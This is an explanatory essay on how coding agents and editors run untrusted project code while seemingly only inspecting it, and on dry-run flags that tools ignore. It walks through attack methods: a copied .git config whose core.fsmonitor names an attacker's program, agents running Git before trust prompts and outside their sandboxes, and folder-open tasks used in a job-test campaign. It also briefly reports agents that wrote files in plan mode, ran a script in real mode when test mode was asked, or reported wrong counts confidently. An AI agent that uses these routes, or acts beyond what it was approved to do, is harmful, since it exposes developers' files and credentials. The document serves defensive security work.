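Many of the tools people use to look through an unfamiliar software project before running it also run code, and the project's own files can determine which code. A project may name a program that checks its style, compiles it or lists its tests, and the developer's tools then start that program automatically. This saves time on a trusted project, but it also lets a stranger whose project the developer opens run a program with the developer's access to files, passwords and cloud accounts.

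### How "git status" can start a program

Git keeps a history of a project's files, and developers call a project that uses it a repository. The command "git status" lists the files that have changed since the last saved version, so it seems read-only. Coding agents often run it as soon as they start.

To find the changes, Git refreshes its index, a record of the files it tracks. Checking every file is slow in a large project, so since 2018 Git has had a setting, core.fsmonitor, that can name a helper program to report which files may have changed. Git looks for settings in several places, and those in the repository's own ".git" folder override the user's. An attacker can exploit this, as Steven, in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, explained in March 2022:

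1. The attacker prepares a repository whose settings name a program of the attacker's choice as the helper.
2. A developer opens the folder with software that runs "git status".
3. Git reads the setting and starts the program.
4. If the program doesn't return a usable list of files, Git checks them all itself, so the developer still sees a normal result.

Suppose a client sends a developer a zip file containing such a project. The developer asks an agent to plan a bug fix, reads the plan and rejects it.

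P = {}

A = {the attacker's program has run}

An ordinary clone does not deliver these settings, because Git copies the project's files and history but creates a new ".git" configuration for the copy. The attacker therefore has to get the developer to accept a project folder that already contains a ".git" folder, for example in an archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick.

One way around this limit is a "bare" repository, which has no ".git" folder and keeps its settings among its other files. Git does not store a ".git" folder inside another repository, but it stores a bare repository there, so a clone can include one. Steven found that running "git status" was safe at the top of such a project but dangerous in the subfolder that contained the bare repository. In May 2026, GCVE's *GHSA-9CCR-R5HG-74GF* (2026) recorded this flaw in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent.

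### Why Git's maintainers have not removed the setting

Researchers at the security company Sonar independently found the same weakness in 2021. They and Steven both showed that it affected popular code editors, and also shell prompts that display the state of the current repository. With such a prompt, the program ran as soon as a developer entered the folder.

Git's maintainers regard settings that start programs as features, and had no plans in 2022 to change them. According to a 2017 message from Git's mailing list, which Steven quotes, a fix would be difficult because so many settings can start programs that anyone marking the unsafe ones would probably miss some, and disabling them by default would affect many users. Some editor companies told Steven that Git should nevertheless be safe to run on an untrusted repository.

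The maintainers have a reasonable case, because large projects benefit from these settings and Git can't easily tell whether the developer or a stranger wrote them. But their decision means that the developers of every program that calls Git have to know about the danger. In December 2021, Microsoft changed Visual Studio Code (VS Code) to run Git only in folders the user had marked as trusted, and JetBrains did much the same in its editors. The developers of several AI agents later repeated the mistake of running Git in folders the user hadn't said they trusted.

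### GitSpawn

On September 1, 2026, Manifold Security published eight findings about seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agents ran Git in the background to check the current branch and changed files, without disabling dangerous settings in the repository.

| Agent | When the attacker's program could run | Status on September 1 |
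|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | before the user accepted the trust prompt | fixed in version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | before the user accepted the trust prompt | still open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | while Codex gathered information about the repository | command-line version fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | during background Git calls | fixed |
| goose | when the user started a code review | fixed in 1.44.0 |
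| Grok Build | at the user's first keystroke | still open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | before the user accepted the trust prompt | still open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | before the user logged in | still open in 0.22.3 |

Approval prompts did not help because an agent's permission system checks the commands that the model requests, and here the agent's own startup code called Git. In goose, the attacker's program ran before the agent had contacted a model, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026). Approval would have been a weak defense even if the model had requested the command, since a user who sees "git status" has no reason to refuse it.

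The sandboxes failed for a similar reason. A sandbox restricts what a program and, usually, any programs it starts can reach. But Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, which reproduces OpenAI's description of the Codex flaw, states that the helper ran "outside Codex's command sandbox". Codex had a sandbox for the model's commands but did not use it for its own Git calls.

The attacker still has to deliver a folder, which makes the attack much less dangerous than one that works through any website. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) rates the Codex flaw 7.3 out of 10 and does not list it as known to have been exploited. Other researchers had already found some of these flaws, though. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, counts five Manifold reports that companies closed as duplicates. xAI had closed an earlier report about Grok Build as merely informative. The developers of Hermes did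 not assess Manifold's report despite six attempts to contact them.

### Why the flaw kept coming back in Claude Code

Anthropic had fixed a version of this flaw before. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Claude Code originally ran "git status" before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, stopped doing so, but Claude Code still ran five other Git commands before asking. One of them listed the project's history, and Nizry found two settings that together made Git verify signatures in that history with a program the repository specified. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.71.

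By June 2026, Manifold had found the original startup behavior again in version 2.1.193. Anthropic fixed it within days, but Manifold then found that the newer cloud review command also ran Git before the trust prompt. The agent removed some dangerous settings from that call but missed another that could start a program. Manifold has not published the name of that setting.

paddo tested the startup flaw in version 2.1.259, and the program did not run. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* later found that versions from 2.1.263 on contain overrides for the file monitor and two other settings. grith took this as a sign that Anthropic had closed the cloud review path too, but since that path used a different, unnamed setting, the overrides don't establish it.

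OpenAI had the same difficulty with the number of settings. On September 1, it published three separate advisories for Codex, covering the file monitor, the setting that locates Git's hooks (programs that Git runs at certain steps), and filters that process files.

### Tasks that run when a folder opens

Code editors can also run a project's programs without using Git. A VS Code project can include a file that defines "tasks", such as compiling the code, and can set a task to run when someone opens the folder. This file is an ordinary part of the project, so cloning the project copies it too.

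VS Code uses Workspace Trust to prevent abuse. Until the user trusts a folder, the editor opens it in Restricted Mode, which blocks or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, AI agents and many extensions. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, even trying to list the project's tasks prompts a request for trust.

Cursor, an AI code editor, uses the same kind of task file. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) reported that Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust turned off, so tasks set to run when a folder is opened ran immediately, without a prompt. Cursor replied that users could turn the feature on. That left users to discover the danger themselves, and those most likely to open a stranger's project without thinking are unlikely to have changed the setting.

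Cursor's command-line agent had a related flaw in 2026. When asked to work in a separate copy of a project, the agent ran a setup command from a file in the repository before it showed the trust prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the command ran outside the sandbox even if the user had turned it on. Three days after Manifold reported the flaw, Cursor changed the agent to show the prompt first, but according to Manifold the command still ran outside the sandbox.

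Two other editors had a trust feature that didn't cover everything:

- Zed ran the program named in a repository's Git settings even if the user had opened the folder in untrusted mode, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44465* (2026). Version 0.227.1 fixed this.
- Theia, a platform for building code editors, ran Git as soon as it detected a repository. Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Arbitrary code execution via untrusted git repository configuration* notes that a buried bare repository made an ordinary clone enough for an attack. Version 1.70.0 fixed this.

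Theia had also run project tasks without asking whether the user trusted the project. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Theia/Task package* describes how a project could combine a malicious task with settings that turned off confirmation for the editor's AI tools, so that sending a chat message could start the task.

### What happens when people click "trust"

Attackers already use folder-open tasks. *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a campaign that researchers attribute to North Korea. The attackers send a developer a repository, often as a test for a job application. When the developer opens it, VS Code asks whether they trust its author. If they say yes, a task downloads a program that contacts the attackers every five seconds for instructions.

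In a discussion of these attacks, Daniel Imms of the VS Code team argued that the editor had worked as designed. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) quotes him as writing that it is "really on the user" not to mark a project as trusted if they don't actually trust it. Critics replied that people click through the warning without understanding it. One had used VS Code for years and still didn't know exactly what Restricted Mode did.

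Imms was right that the warning appeared and described the risk, but a job applicant has to open the project to do the test, and the prompt appears before they can read any of the code. Imms doubted that Microsoft would ever open everything in Restricted Mode, because it would cause confusion, but within months Microsoft did something close to that. GitHub (2026) describes a change in the June releases that lets people browse a new folder before deciding whether to trust it. The editor now opens unfamiliar folders in Restricted Mode and shows a banner instead of a dialog.

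Trust prompts in coding agents also cover a lot. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports Anthropic's position that accepting the prompt means consenting to the project's entire configuration. Datadog Security Labs tested what a trusted project's settings could do before the user typed anything. In Codex, they could start an attacker's program as an MCP server. In Claude Code, they could change the folders the computer searches for programs, so that the agent's automatic Git checks ran a file from the project instead of Git.

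### Reading dependencies, source code and tests

Other tools run project code because they can't fully answer a question about the project without doing so.

A project usually depends on packages written by other people. Some projects list these dependencies, while others compute them in code. Gradle, a build tool for Java, uses build files that are programs, so it has to run them before it can report what the project needs. Python packages in source form can also compute their dependencies, and the installer pip may have to run a package's build code even when it is only downloading the package. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* warns that Snyk's security scanner may execute code on the user's computer when it calls a package manager to get dependency information.

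Installing a JavaScript package with npm can run the package's own scripts. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-58374* describes a flaw in Roo Code, a coding agent whose default list of approved commands included "npm install". If the user had turned on automatic approval, a malicious project could run its own script when the agent installed the dependencies.

Editors also run some of a project's code to analyze it. A Rust project may include a build script that generates some of its source code. rust-analyzer, a language server (a program that gives an editor features such as autocompletion and error messages), runs such scripts by default because without the generated code it would report errors that don't exist. According to a Microsoft explanation in Lightrun's *General Discussion on Workspace Trust Feature*, the VS Code extension for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript for mistakes, tries to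 load and execute the copy of ESLint in the open folder, which an attacker could have replaced.

Test discovery can run a project's code, though it is easy to mistake for a search. The Python tool pytest can list a project's tests without running them, but it imports the test files to find them, and importing a Python file runs all the statements at its top level. Suppose a test file starts by emptying a test database so that every run begins with a clean one. An agent that uses pytest to count the tests will empty the database without running any of them. If a colleague was using that database to investigate a fault, they lose the evidence. This can happen without malice, and a trust prompt wouldn't prevent it because the developer trusts the project.

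### Comparing the defenses

Trust checks, overrides and isolation each stop different things. The table applies when the defense works as intended and the user has no other defense.

| What would run | Trust check, if the user declines | Overriding known Git settings | Isolating every process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file monitor named in a copied ".git" folder | blocked | blocked | runs with limited access |
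| A program named by a Git setting nobody thought of | blocked | runs | runs with limited access |
| A folder-open task | blocked | runs | runs with limited access |
| A build script or test file | blocked | runs | runs with limited access |

A trust check covers the most cases, but only if every tool waits for it. Claude Code, Zed and Theia all had a trust feature but ran Git without waiting for the user's approval. The check also stops protecting users once they accept, which they often have to do to get any work done. Sonar warned in 2022 that repeated prompts can lead to "decision fatigue".

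Overriding settings lets the agent use Git on an untrusted folder. grith compared three ways of running "git status" on a repository with a harmless test program as its file monitor:

- With Git's default settings, the program ran.
- With safe.bareRepository set to "explicit", the program also ran. Git introduced this option in October 2022 to block buried bare repositories, so it does nothing about an ordinary repository with a dangerous setting.
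- With the file monitor setting blanked for that one command, the program did not run.

Blanking a setting is easy and doesn't bother the user. But developers have to do it for every Git call in the agent, including those they add later, and they have to know all the settings that matter. Sonar thought it would be very hard to list the safe settings, and the history of Claude Code supports this. Overriding settings also does nothing if the project substitutes its own program for Git, as in Datadog's test.

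Isolation limits what unwanted code can reach when it does run. It has to cover the agent, the programs it starts and any programs that those start in turn. grith sells a supervisor that does this and tested it with a file monitor that tried to steal a decoy private key. The supervisor paused the attempt to read the key until a person approved it, and refused attempts to change the key's permissions and delete the evidence. The company was testing its own product on one attack, but the approach is sound because it doesn't depend on identifying which setting started the program.

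Sonar recommends opening strangers' code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterward. This is a simpler form of isolation, but it can't protect anything the user puts inside it. If the virtual machine has the developer's cloud password and an internet connection, a malicious build script can still send the password to an attacker. The script can also alter the project's files, and the agent may then base its plan on them.

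### Inspecting a project as text

While planning, an agent can avoid much of the problem by reading files as text. For example, opening a Git settings file in a text viewer doesn't start the programs named in it.

| Question | What to read | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which branch is this? | the HEAD file in the ".git" folder | which files have changed |
| What does the project depend on? | its dependency files | dependencies that the build works out in code |
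| Which tests does it have? | the test files, searching for test names | tests that the code generates |

A developer who receives a whole folder can also clone it before giving it to an agent. The clone leaves out the original's Git settings, but it also leaves out uncommitted changes, and it keeps buried bare repositories and tasks that run when the folder is opened.

For most bug fixes, the agent can write a useful plan from the text alone. If it needs an exact list of dependencies or tests, it should treat the command that produces the list as running the project's code, and include it in the preview for the user to approve.

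## Dry-run flags that tools ignore or only partly honour

Many commands that change data offer a dry run, usually requested with the flag "--dry-run". The flag makes a deletion nominally read-only, so an agent may run the command while planning, without asking anyone. But if any part of the program that makes a change fails to check the flag, the deletion happens during the preview. Bug reports show this failure in five places, from the code that reads the command line to outside services that the program calls.

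### The parser mistakes the flag for a value

pt-archiver, part of a set of MySQL tools called Percona Toolkit, moves or deletes old database rows. In July 2013, Jervin R, in *pt-archiver deletes data despite --dry-run*, described three runs of much the same job on a test database. The main difference was the order of the options.

| Run | Order of the relevant options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | --purge --dry-run ... --optimize --primary-key-only | printed the SQL commands |
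| 2 | --optimize --primary-key-only --purge --dry-run | printed the SQL commands |
| 3 | --optimize --dry-run --purge --primary-key-only | deleted 19,385 rows |

The "--optimize" option needs a value (d, s or ds), which the user had left out. In the third run, the parser, the code that interprets the command line, did the following:

1. It read "--optimize" and took the next word, "--dry-run", as its value.
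2. It read "--purge" as an instruction to delete rows.
3. It reached the end of the line without having switched on the dry run, so the program deleted the rows.

The program didn't check whether "--dry-run" was a sensible value for "--optimize", so it gave no error. A safety filter that searched the command for "--dry-run" would have allowed the command.

The first two runs had the same fault, as "--optimize" consumed "--primary-key-only", which should have limited the query to the table's key. The previews did show a sign of the problem, because the printed SQL listed seven columns, but few people would have noticed it.

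Daniel Nichter, who fixed the bug, found that it affected every option that took text, in every tool in the set. It had seldom caused obvious harm because an option mistaken for another option's value is usually an invalid value. For example, a program that takes "--foo" as the name of an input file stops because no such file exists.

### One command never reads the flag

A program can also parse the flag correctly and then ignore it. git hop, a tool for managing several working copies of a Git project, defined "--dry-run" for all its commands, but the code for "git hop prune" never checked it, so the command accepted the flag and removed the records it was supposed to list. None of the project's 695 tests at the time caught this.

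The tools for the Go programming language had a similar bug in 2018. The "-n" option makes "go clean" print its commands without running them. A user reported that "go clean -n -modcache" printed dry-run output but deleted the cache of downloaded modules. Go's issue tracker has a matching report about another cache. Go can download or rebuild the contents of these caches, so the user mostly lost time, but the output didn't show that anything had been deleted.

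The evidence about the backup program Duplicati is weaker. In the forum thread *Dry-run Flag Not Documented Correctly*, a user reported that the "purge" command removed a file from a backup despite the dry-run flag, but couldn't reproduce this later. Another user said that the related command "purge-broken-files" ignored the flag too.

Coding agents have had the same trouble with their own preview modes. In *--plan flag in CLI executes changes instead of planning only*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent set "--plan" and asked the agent to plan a small JavaScript file, but it wrote the file to disk. This happened in the mode meant for automated scripts, which run unattended. Cursor's staff called it a known issue.

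### Only some steps check the flag

npm keeps the packages it installs for a JavaScript project in a folder called node_modules. According to npm's documentation, the "npm ci" command removes any existing node_modules folder before it installs the project's packages. In March 2024, cod1r (2024) submitted a fix because "npm ci --dry-run" removed the folder too. The command had no check for the flag around the deletion, so the preview left the project without its packages.

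npm's *fix* skips the deletion during a dry run, but a reviewer pointed out that the prediction then has a different starting point from a real run. If a project has 300 packages, all installed and up to date, a real run empties the folder and installs all 300. The dry run starts with a full folder, so it may find nothing to install. The reviewer accepted the change anyway because it was better than deleting the folder.

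### The flag doesn't reach another program

A program that respects a dry-run flag may call a plugin, script or remote service that never receives it. PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, has a dry-run option called -WhatIf. Marquette explains in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* that calling a function with -WhatIf turns on a setting that the commands it calls normally inherit. They don't inherit it when one script module (a package of PowerShell functions) calls a function in another.

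Suppose a module that tidies a file server calls a second module to delete old reports. When a user runs the first module with -WhatIf, it lists the changes it would make itself, but the second module doesn't receive the setting and deletes the reports. Each module passes its own tests because the fault appears only when they work together. Marquette considers this very dangerous and advises developers to pass the setting explicitly in every call. Munro (2019) described it as a long-standing issue that also affects scripts.

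Kubernetes runs programs across groups of computers, based on descriptions that users send it. An organization can add admission webhooks, which are services that Kubernetes consults before it saves a description. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that each webhook receives the request and sends back a decision. A webhook could also do something else at that point, such as reserve a network address. During a dry run, Kubernetes can leave the description unsaved, but it can't stop the webhook from reserving the address.

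The developer of a webhook must therefore declare its side effects. The text of the rule, which Materialize reproduces in its software documentation, gives these values:

- None: the webhook has no side effects.
- NoneOnDryRun: the webhook has side effects, but not during a dry run.
- Some or Unknown, which only an older version of the interface accepts: Kubernetes refuses any dry run that would involve the webhook.

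Red Hat's copy of the rule also requires developers of webhooks with side effects to provide a way to undo those effects. Being able to undo them matters in real runs too, because a later check may reject the request after the webhook has acted.

The refusal can disrupt other software. Koski reported in *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support* that the deployment tool Juju had added a webhook that didn't support dry runs. Because of the webhook, the networking software Istio couldn't finish checking the cluster while starting up. Kirillov dealt with the same kind of error in another deployment tool, werf, in *fix(server-dry-run): fix "admission webhook ... does not support dry-run*. But in both cases the developers got an error they could act on, whereas a PowerShell user gets a preview that looks complete.

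A developer who declares NoneOnDryRun must also write the code that checks for a dry run. Kubernetes relies on the declaration and can't verify that the code works.

### The dry run acts in order to predict

Some programs can get the information they need only by taking an action, even in a dry run. A Go user ran "go clean -modcache -n" with the name of a package that wasn't on the computer, expecting to see the deletion commands. Go downloaded the package's module first. hyangah (2019) had already found in *cmd/go* that "go clean" with a package name could even change go.mod, the file that lists a project's dependencies. Go's developers have since made "go clean" reject a package name used with "-modcache".

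Some package tools have to run a project's build code to find its dependencies, and PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN ANALYZE has to run a statement to measure its execution. A preview can't skip these steps because it needs their results. The program can only give a less exact answer or tell the user beforehand what it has to run.

A dry run that contacts another server is a milder case. Warne, a programmer, praised dry runs in a January 2026 article after adding one to a program that creates and uploads reports. Warne used it almost every day and found it "safe to run without thinking". It logs in to the file server and lists its files, which confirms that the password and configuration work. This is a sensible design, although the server may record each login.

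### Different names and meanings

Even a single program may spell the flag inconsistently. Beal (2022), in *RFC*, searched the source code of Fossil, a version control program, and found "dryrun" in 7 files and "dry-run" in 13, with some files containing both. Beal proposed using "--dry-run" everywhere and letting the old spelling cause an error. Somebody suggested keeping the old spelling as an undocumented alternative, but Beal thought this would confuse people, who would then expect it to work in every command. An error would break any script that used the old flag, but Beal considered that much better than having the script run for real.

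Tools for AI agents vary even more. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists an argument called "dryRun" for its BigQuery database, while AirMCP's *Dev / Test Plugins* uses "_dryrun". *Add dry_run parameter to file editing tools* uses "dry_run", which takes "diff" or "new-source" rather than true or false.

Dry-run flags may also check different things. Kubernetes' command-line program, kubectl, has a client mode that only prints the description it would send, and a server mode that sends it to the server for checking. In Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual servers, a dry run checks only whether the user has permission, and returns an error called DryRunOperation if they do. Docker's agent program uses the flag to test an agent's configuration by starting the agent without executing anything.

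| Dry run | What the user learns | What the user doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| kubectl, client mode | what the computer would send | whether Kubernetes would accept it |
| kubectl, server mode | whether Kubernetes and its webhooks would accept it | whether the program would then start |
| Amazon EC2 | whether the user has permission | whether the request would otherwise succeed |
| BigQuery | whether the query is valid, with statistics about the job | the results |
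| Docker's agent program | whether the agent starts | what the agent would do |

npm's developers disagreed about which kind theirs should be. One wanted the dry run of "npm ci" to check that npm had permission to delete the folder. Another replied that the usual way to check a permission in Node, the system npm runs on, is to attempt the operation, and that a dry run should only tell the user what npm would try to do. By that definition, a successful dry run doesn't mean that the real run will work.

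Short flags are easier to misread. In the thread *Agent -p without --force modifies .txt files*, a Cursor user expected "-p" to show a proposed edit without making it. The flag stands for "print" and sends the agent's answers to the console, but the agent can still write files and run commands.

### Changes between the dry run and the real run

A correct dry run describes the system at the time it runs. pt-archiver's preview prints the SQL commands but not the rows they would delete. The condition in the 2013 report covered every row with an identifier above 900,000. If a website adds 500 rows with higher identifiers after the preview, the real run may delete them too, even though they didn't exist when the user approved the command.

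*Faithful Dry Run*, design advice from Agent First CLI, notes that the prediction can also be incomplete from the start. It describes a past Terraform bug in which plans sometimes omitted changes that plugins worked out only when the user applied the plan. If a plan lists three changes and the program makes five, the agent has started an operation it never agreed to.

To narrow this gap, a program can save the list of rows from the dry run and limit the real run to those rows. If a row has changed since the dry run, the program can stop and show the user a new preview. Saving the list takes more storage for a large deletion. If a service doesn't provide such a list, the agent can do little except repeat the dry run just before acting.

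### Arguments that a tool doesn't define

An agent can also request a dry run from a tool that doesn't offer one. Each MCP tool describes its arguments in a format called JSON Schema, which by default allows extra arguments that the description doesn't mention. A developer can forbid them by setting "additionalProperties" to false.

Suppose a tool called delete_notes takes one argument, the name of a folder. To preview the deletion, an agent calls the tool with the folder "2024" and adds "dry_run": true.

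1. The server checks the arguments. The folder is text, as the schema requires, and the schema doesn't forbid others.
2. The server's software drops "dry_run", because the deletion function has no such argument.
3. The function deletes the 12 notes in the folder and reports success.

P = {}

A = {12 notes deleted}

A person reviewing a tool call might not notice that the tool ignores or only partly honours its dry-run flag. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, but here the inputs include `dry_run: true`, which suggests that the call will change nothing.

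The same specification requires servers to validate all inputs, but an unsupported dry-run flag still passes validation if the schema allows extra arguments. The specification recommends forbidding extra arguments only for tools that take no arguments, and most of its own examples allow them. According to a later proposal from the Model Context Protocol project, an earlier definition of the schema allowed only the type, the list of arguments and the list of required ones, so it had no setting for forbidding extra arguments.

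Common libraries don't reject undeclared arguments by default. The generated schemas shown in *Tools*, Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s guide to its official Python library, don't forbid extra arguments. The library does reject values of the wrong type or outside the allowed range, so a developer could easily assume that it rejects unknown names too. Srclight, which makes *ironmcp*, an add-on that rejects undeclared arguments, says that most MCP libraries silently drop them, including the official PHP library. Srclight has an interest in describing the problem as common, but the schemas in the official guide are consistent with its account.

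A library's "strict" mode may not help either. In FastMCP, another Python library, it mainly stops the server from converting values, such as the text "10" into the number 10. It checks inputs against the tool's schema, but that alone can't catch an extra argument that the schema allows.

#### Would an agent make this mistake?

Agents sometimes send arguments that a tool doesn't define. In *Cursro agent does not respect the input schema of MCP tools*, Cursor's staff said that lighter models sometimes make up argument names even when the schema is clear. Dry runs are common enough that "dry_run" is an easy name to guess, especially when neighboring tools have it. *Add dry_run parameter to file_write tool* (bhauman, 2025) added the argument to `file_write` after the other editing tools in its group already had it. Until then, an agent that had been using the other tools could easily have sent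 "dry_run" to `file_write` too.

The documented cases of dropped arguments involve arguments other than dry-run flags. *How a subtle MCP server bug almost cost me $230 a month* (Traub) describes an agent that tried to fill in custom fields in a project management tool. The update tool didn't define that argument, so it dropped the values and reported success. Traub's logs contained 16 such attempts across 7 tasks, each of which wasted about 93,000 tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). *When an Agent Tool Call Becomes a Real Request* (Romitelli, 2026) describes a recruiter's date filter that was lost between an agent's tool call and the database. The agent confidently reported a count of the wrong candidates.

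In Traub's case, a change didn't happen, and the agent could notice and retry. If a tool drops "dry_run", it makes a change nobody approved, and checking afterward is too late. But the mechanism is the same, so the lack of a published dry-run case is only weak evidence that tools don't drop the flag. The owner of the deleted notes might also blame the agent for ignoring an instruction, since agents do that too. In *There seems to be a safety issue*, a user reports that an agent finished rewriting a script and then ran it in real mode instead of test mode.

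The agent's software can prevent the mistake by checking each call against the tool's schema and blocking any call with a dry-run argument that the schema doesn't list. This works even if the server doesn't check its arguments, but it can't show whether a tool that lists the argument implements it correctly.

### Designs that fail safely

No single design prevents all these failures.

| Failure | Dry run as the default | Rejecting unknown options | One guarded layer for writes | Comparing state before and after |
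|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parser swallows the flag | prevents it | no effect | no effect | finds it if the test uses the same order of options |
| A command never reads the flag | no effect | no effect | prevents it | finds it |
| One step lacks a check | no effect | no effect | prevents it | finds it |
| Another program doesn't get the flag | no effect | no effect | prevents it only if that program writes through the layer | finds it if the test covers that program |
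| The dry run acts in order to predict | no effect | no effect | blocks the action, so the prediction may fail | finds it if the test covers the action |
| The tool doesn't define the argument | no effect | prevents it | no effect | no effect |

When a tool does a dry run by default, the user needs a flag to make changes, so a lost flag leaves the data alone. cappylab documents an MCP server for controlling Discord that changes nothing until an administrator sets MCP_DRY_RUN to exactly "false" and the agent confirms the action. The values "0", "no" and the misspelling "fasle" all keep the dry run on. But a safe default wouldn't have helped with "git hop prune", which never read the dry-run setting.

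Rejecting unknown options protects against misspellings as well as invented arguments. Srclight's add-on replies to an unknown argument with an error that includes the words "Nothing was executed", so the agent knows it can safely correct the call. The error message needs to be clear. According to an account on agentops-tools, a site about agent failures, one agent received the error "unrecognized argument" and sent the same call 200 times in four minutes. The account suggests listing the valid arguments in the error.

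Some developers tolerate unknown arguments because other software adds them. The automation tool n8n adds items such as a session identifier to its agents' calls, and some servers reject calls that contain them. A user in *Question about the behavior of MCP Client Tool (HTTP Streaming)* posted code that removes every argument the tool doesn't define. This fixes the rejected calls, but it would also remove "dry_run" if the tool doesn't define it. Removing only the arguments that n8n adds would be safer.

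Developers can avoid relying on a dry-run flag by making the preview a separate tool, such as preview_delete_notes. MCP treats a call to an unknown tool as an error, so nothing runs if an agent calls that tool on a server that doesn't have it.

With a single guarded layer, all changes pass through one piece of code, which checks whether the program is in a dry run. AWS describes an MCP server for the Valkey database that divides operations into reading, writing and administration, and that an administrator can start in read-only mode. One of Warne's readers goes further and writes programs that only print the commands for changing files, then checks the list and sends it to the operating system to run. These programs have no writing steps that a developer could forget to guard.

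The position of the flag check also affects what the preview finds. Marquette places it as close to the change as possible, so that setup and validation still run and their errors appear. Warne's program checks the flag before each major phase and skips the code that creates a report, so the dry run is fast but can't reveal that the report would fail. Agent First CLI recommends using the same code for both runs up to the final guard, because when there are two separate versions, developers change one and forget the other.

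Tests can find missing checks before users do. When Xu (2018), in *clean*, fixed Go's "-n" bug, the change included one. The current version in Go's source code works as follows:

1. It downloads a module and checks that three of its files are in the cache.
2. It runs "go clean -modcache -n" and checks that the deletion command appears in the output.
3. It checks that the three files are still there.
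4. It runs the command without "-n" and checks that they are gone.

The last step is easy to leave out, but without it the test would also pass if the command never deleted anything. The test for "git hop prune" similarly compares the records file on disk before and after a dry run that finds something to remove.

Such a test covers only what its developer thought to compare. Go's checks on three files wouldn't have revealed that a dry run downloaded another module. A broader test would compare the whole disk before and after the run and record network requests. For a program that calls outside services, it would also need a test copy of each service to check what changed there.

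A command's output should also show whether it did a dry run. alpibrusl's *Dry-run & Idempotency* specifies that a command should end a dry run with exit code 9, which other software can check, and include `"dry_run": true` in its response. If that confirmation is missing, the agent can't undo what the command did, but it can stop before running the next one.

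## How agents decide that a call is safe, and how often the labels are wrong

An agent that explores before asking for approval has to classify each call as a read or a write before running it. The agent can't see a tool's code, so its software relies on outward signs. Any of these signs can be wrong, and then either a harmful call runs without review or the user is asked to approve a harmless one.

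### Signs that a call is safe

| Sign | How a harmful call passes | How a harmless call gets stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | a tool whose name begins with "get" also changes something | the name of a search tool contains "execute" |
| The HTTP method | a service deletes records in response to GET | a service takes searches by POST |
| A label from the server | the developer mislabeled the tool, or lied | the developer left the label out |
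| A list of approved commands | an approved command can write files or start programs | nobody added the command to the list |
| The model's own judgment | the model believes a misleading description | the model misreads an ordinary request as risky |

A function's name is the easiest sign for an agent to use when judging whether a call is safe, but the name may not reveal side effects. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes simulated services in which a function called get_flight_cost stores the price it quotes in a hidden record, which the booking function later uses up.

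Adding other clues to the name may not help much. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, wrote a program to look for destructive tools, meaning tools that can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. It flagged a tool if the name contained a verb such as "delete" and didn't start with a reading verb, if the label or description pointed to permanent changes, or if the code contained a confirmation step. The program flagged 54 of the 319 destructive tools in 40 code repositories that the researchers checked in full, so it missed 83%. That figure includes 131 tools the program never found, whereas an agent gets the full list from the server. Of the 188 destructive tools it did find, the program failed to flag 134, or 71%.

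The HTTP method is an unreliable guide, because some GET requests change data and some POST requests only read it. An agent that calls an MCP tool usually can't see the method, because the tool's code sends the request. Lists of approved commands are too coarse, because a command's effect also depends on its options and on the folder where it runs. Some commands that developers approved as reads turned out to be able to write files or run other programs, as "git status" did in the GitSpawn findings.

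### MCP's four hints

Since March 2025, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server has been able to label each tool with four optional hints. MCP suggests how a client, the software that connects an agent to the server, might use each one.

| Hint | What the server declares | Assumed if the server omits it | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool doesn't modify its environment | false | skip the confirmation |
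| destructiveHint | the tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | show a warning |
| idempotentHint | repeating the call has no further effect | false | retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | the tool deals with outside parties, as a web search does | true | check the output for untrusted content |

A client that follows the defaults treats an unlabeled tool as a write that might destroy something, so if a label is missing, the user is asked to confirm the call instead of losing a file.

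*Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for MCP's official C# library, defines a read-only tool as one that has no side effects beyond using computing resources and doesn't create, update or delete data "in any system". The weather tool that saves each query would not be read-only by this definition, even though it doesn't change the forecast. A query that overloads a production database would still count as read-only, because it only uses computing resources.

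Neither readOnlyHint nor openWorldHint shows whether a call will disclose private data. Both can be accurate for a tool that fetches web pages, even though the address it requests may contain a password. If a tool is labeled read-only and not destructive, OpenAI's Codex CLI runs it without asking the user, whether or not it contacts external systems, according to Yao and colleagues. An accurately labeled tool could therefore leak the password without the user being asked.

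### What an untrusted hint is worth

The current Model Context Protocol specification, released on July 28, 2026, still requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each client decides which servers to trust.

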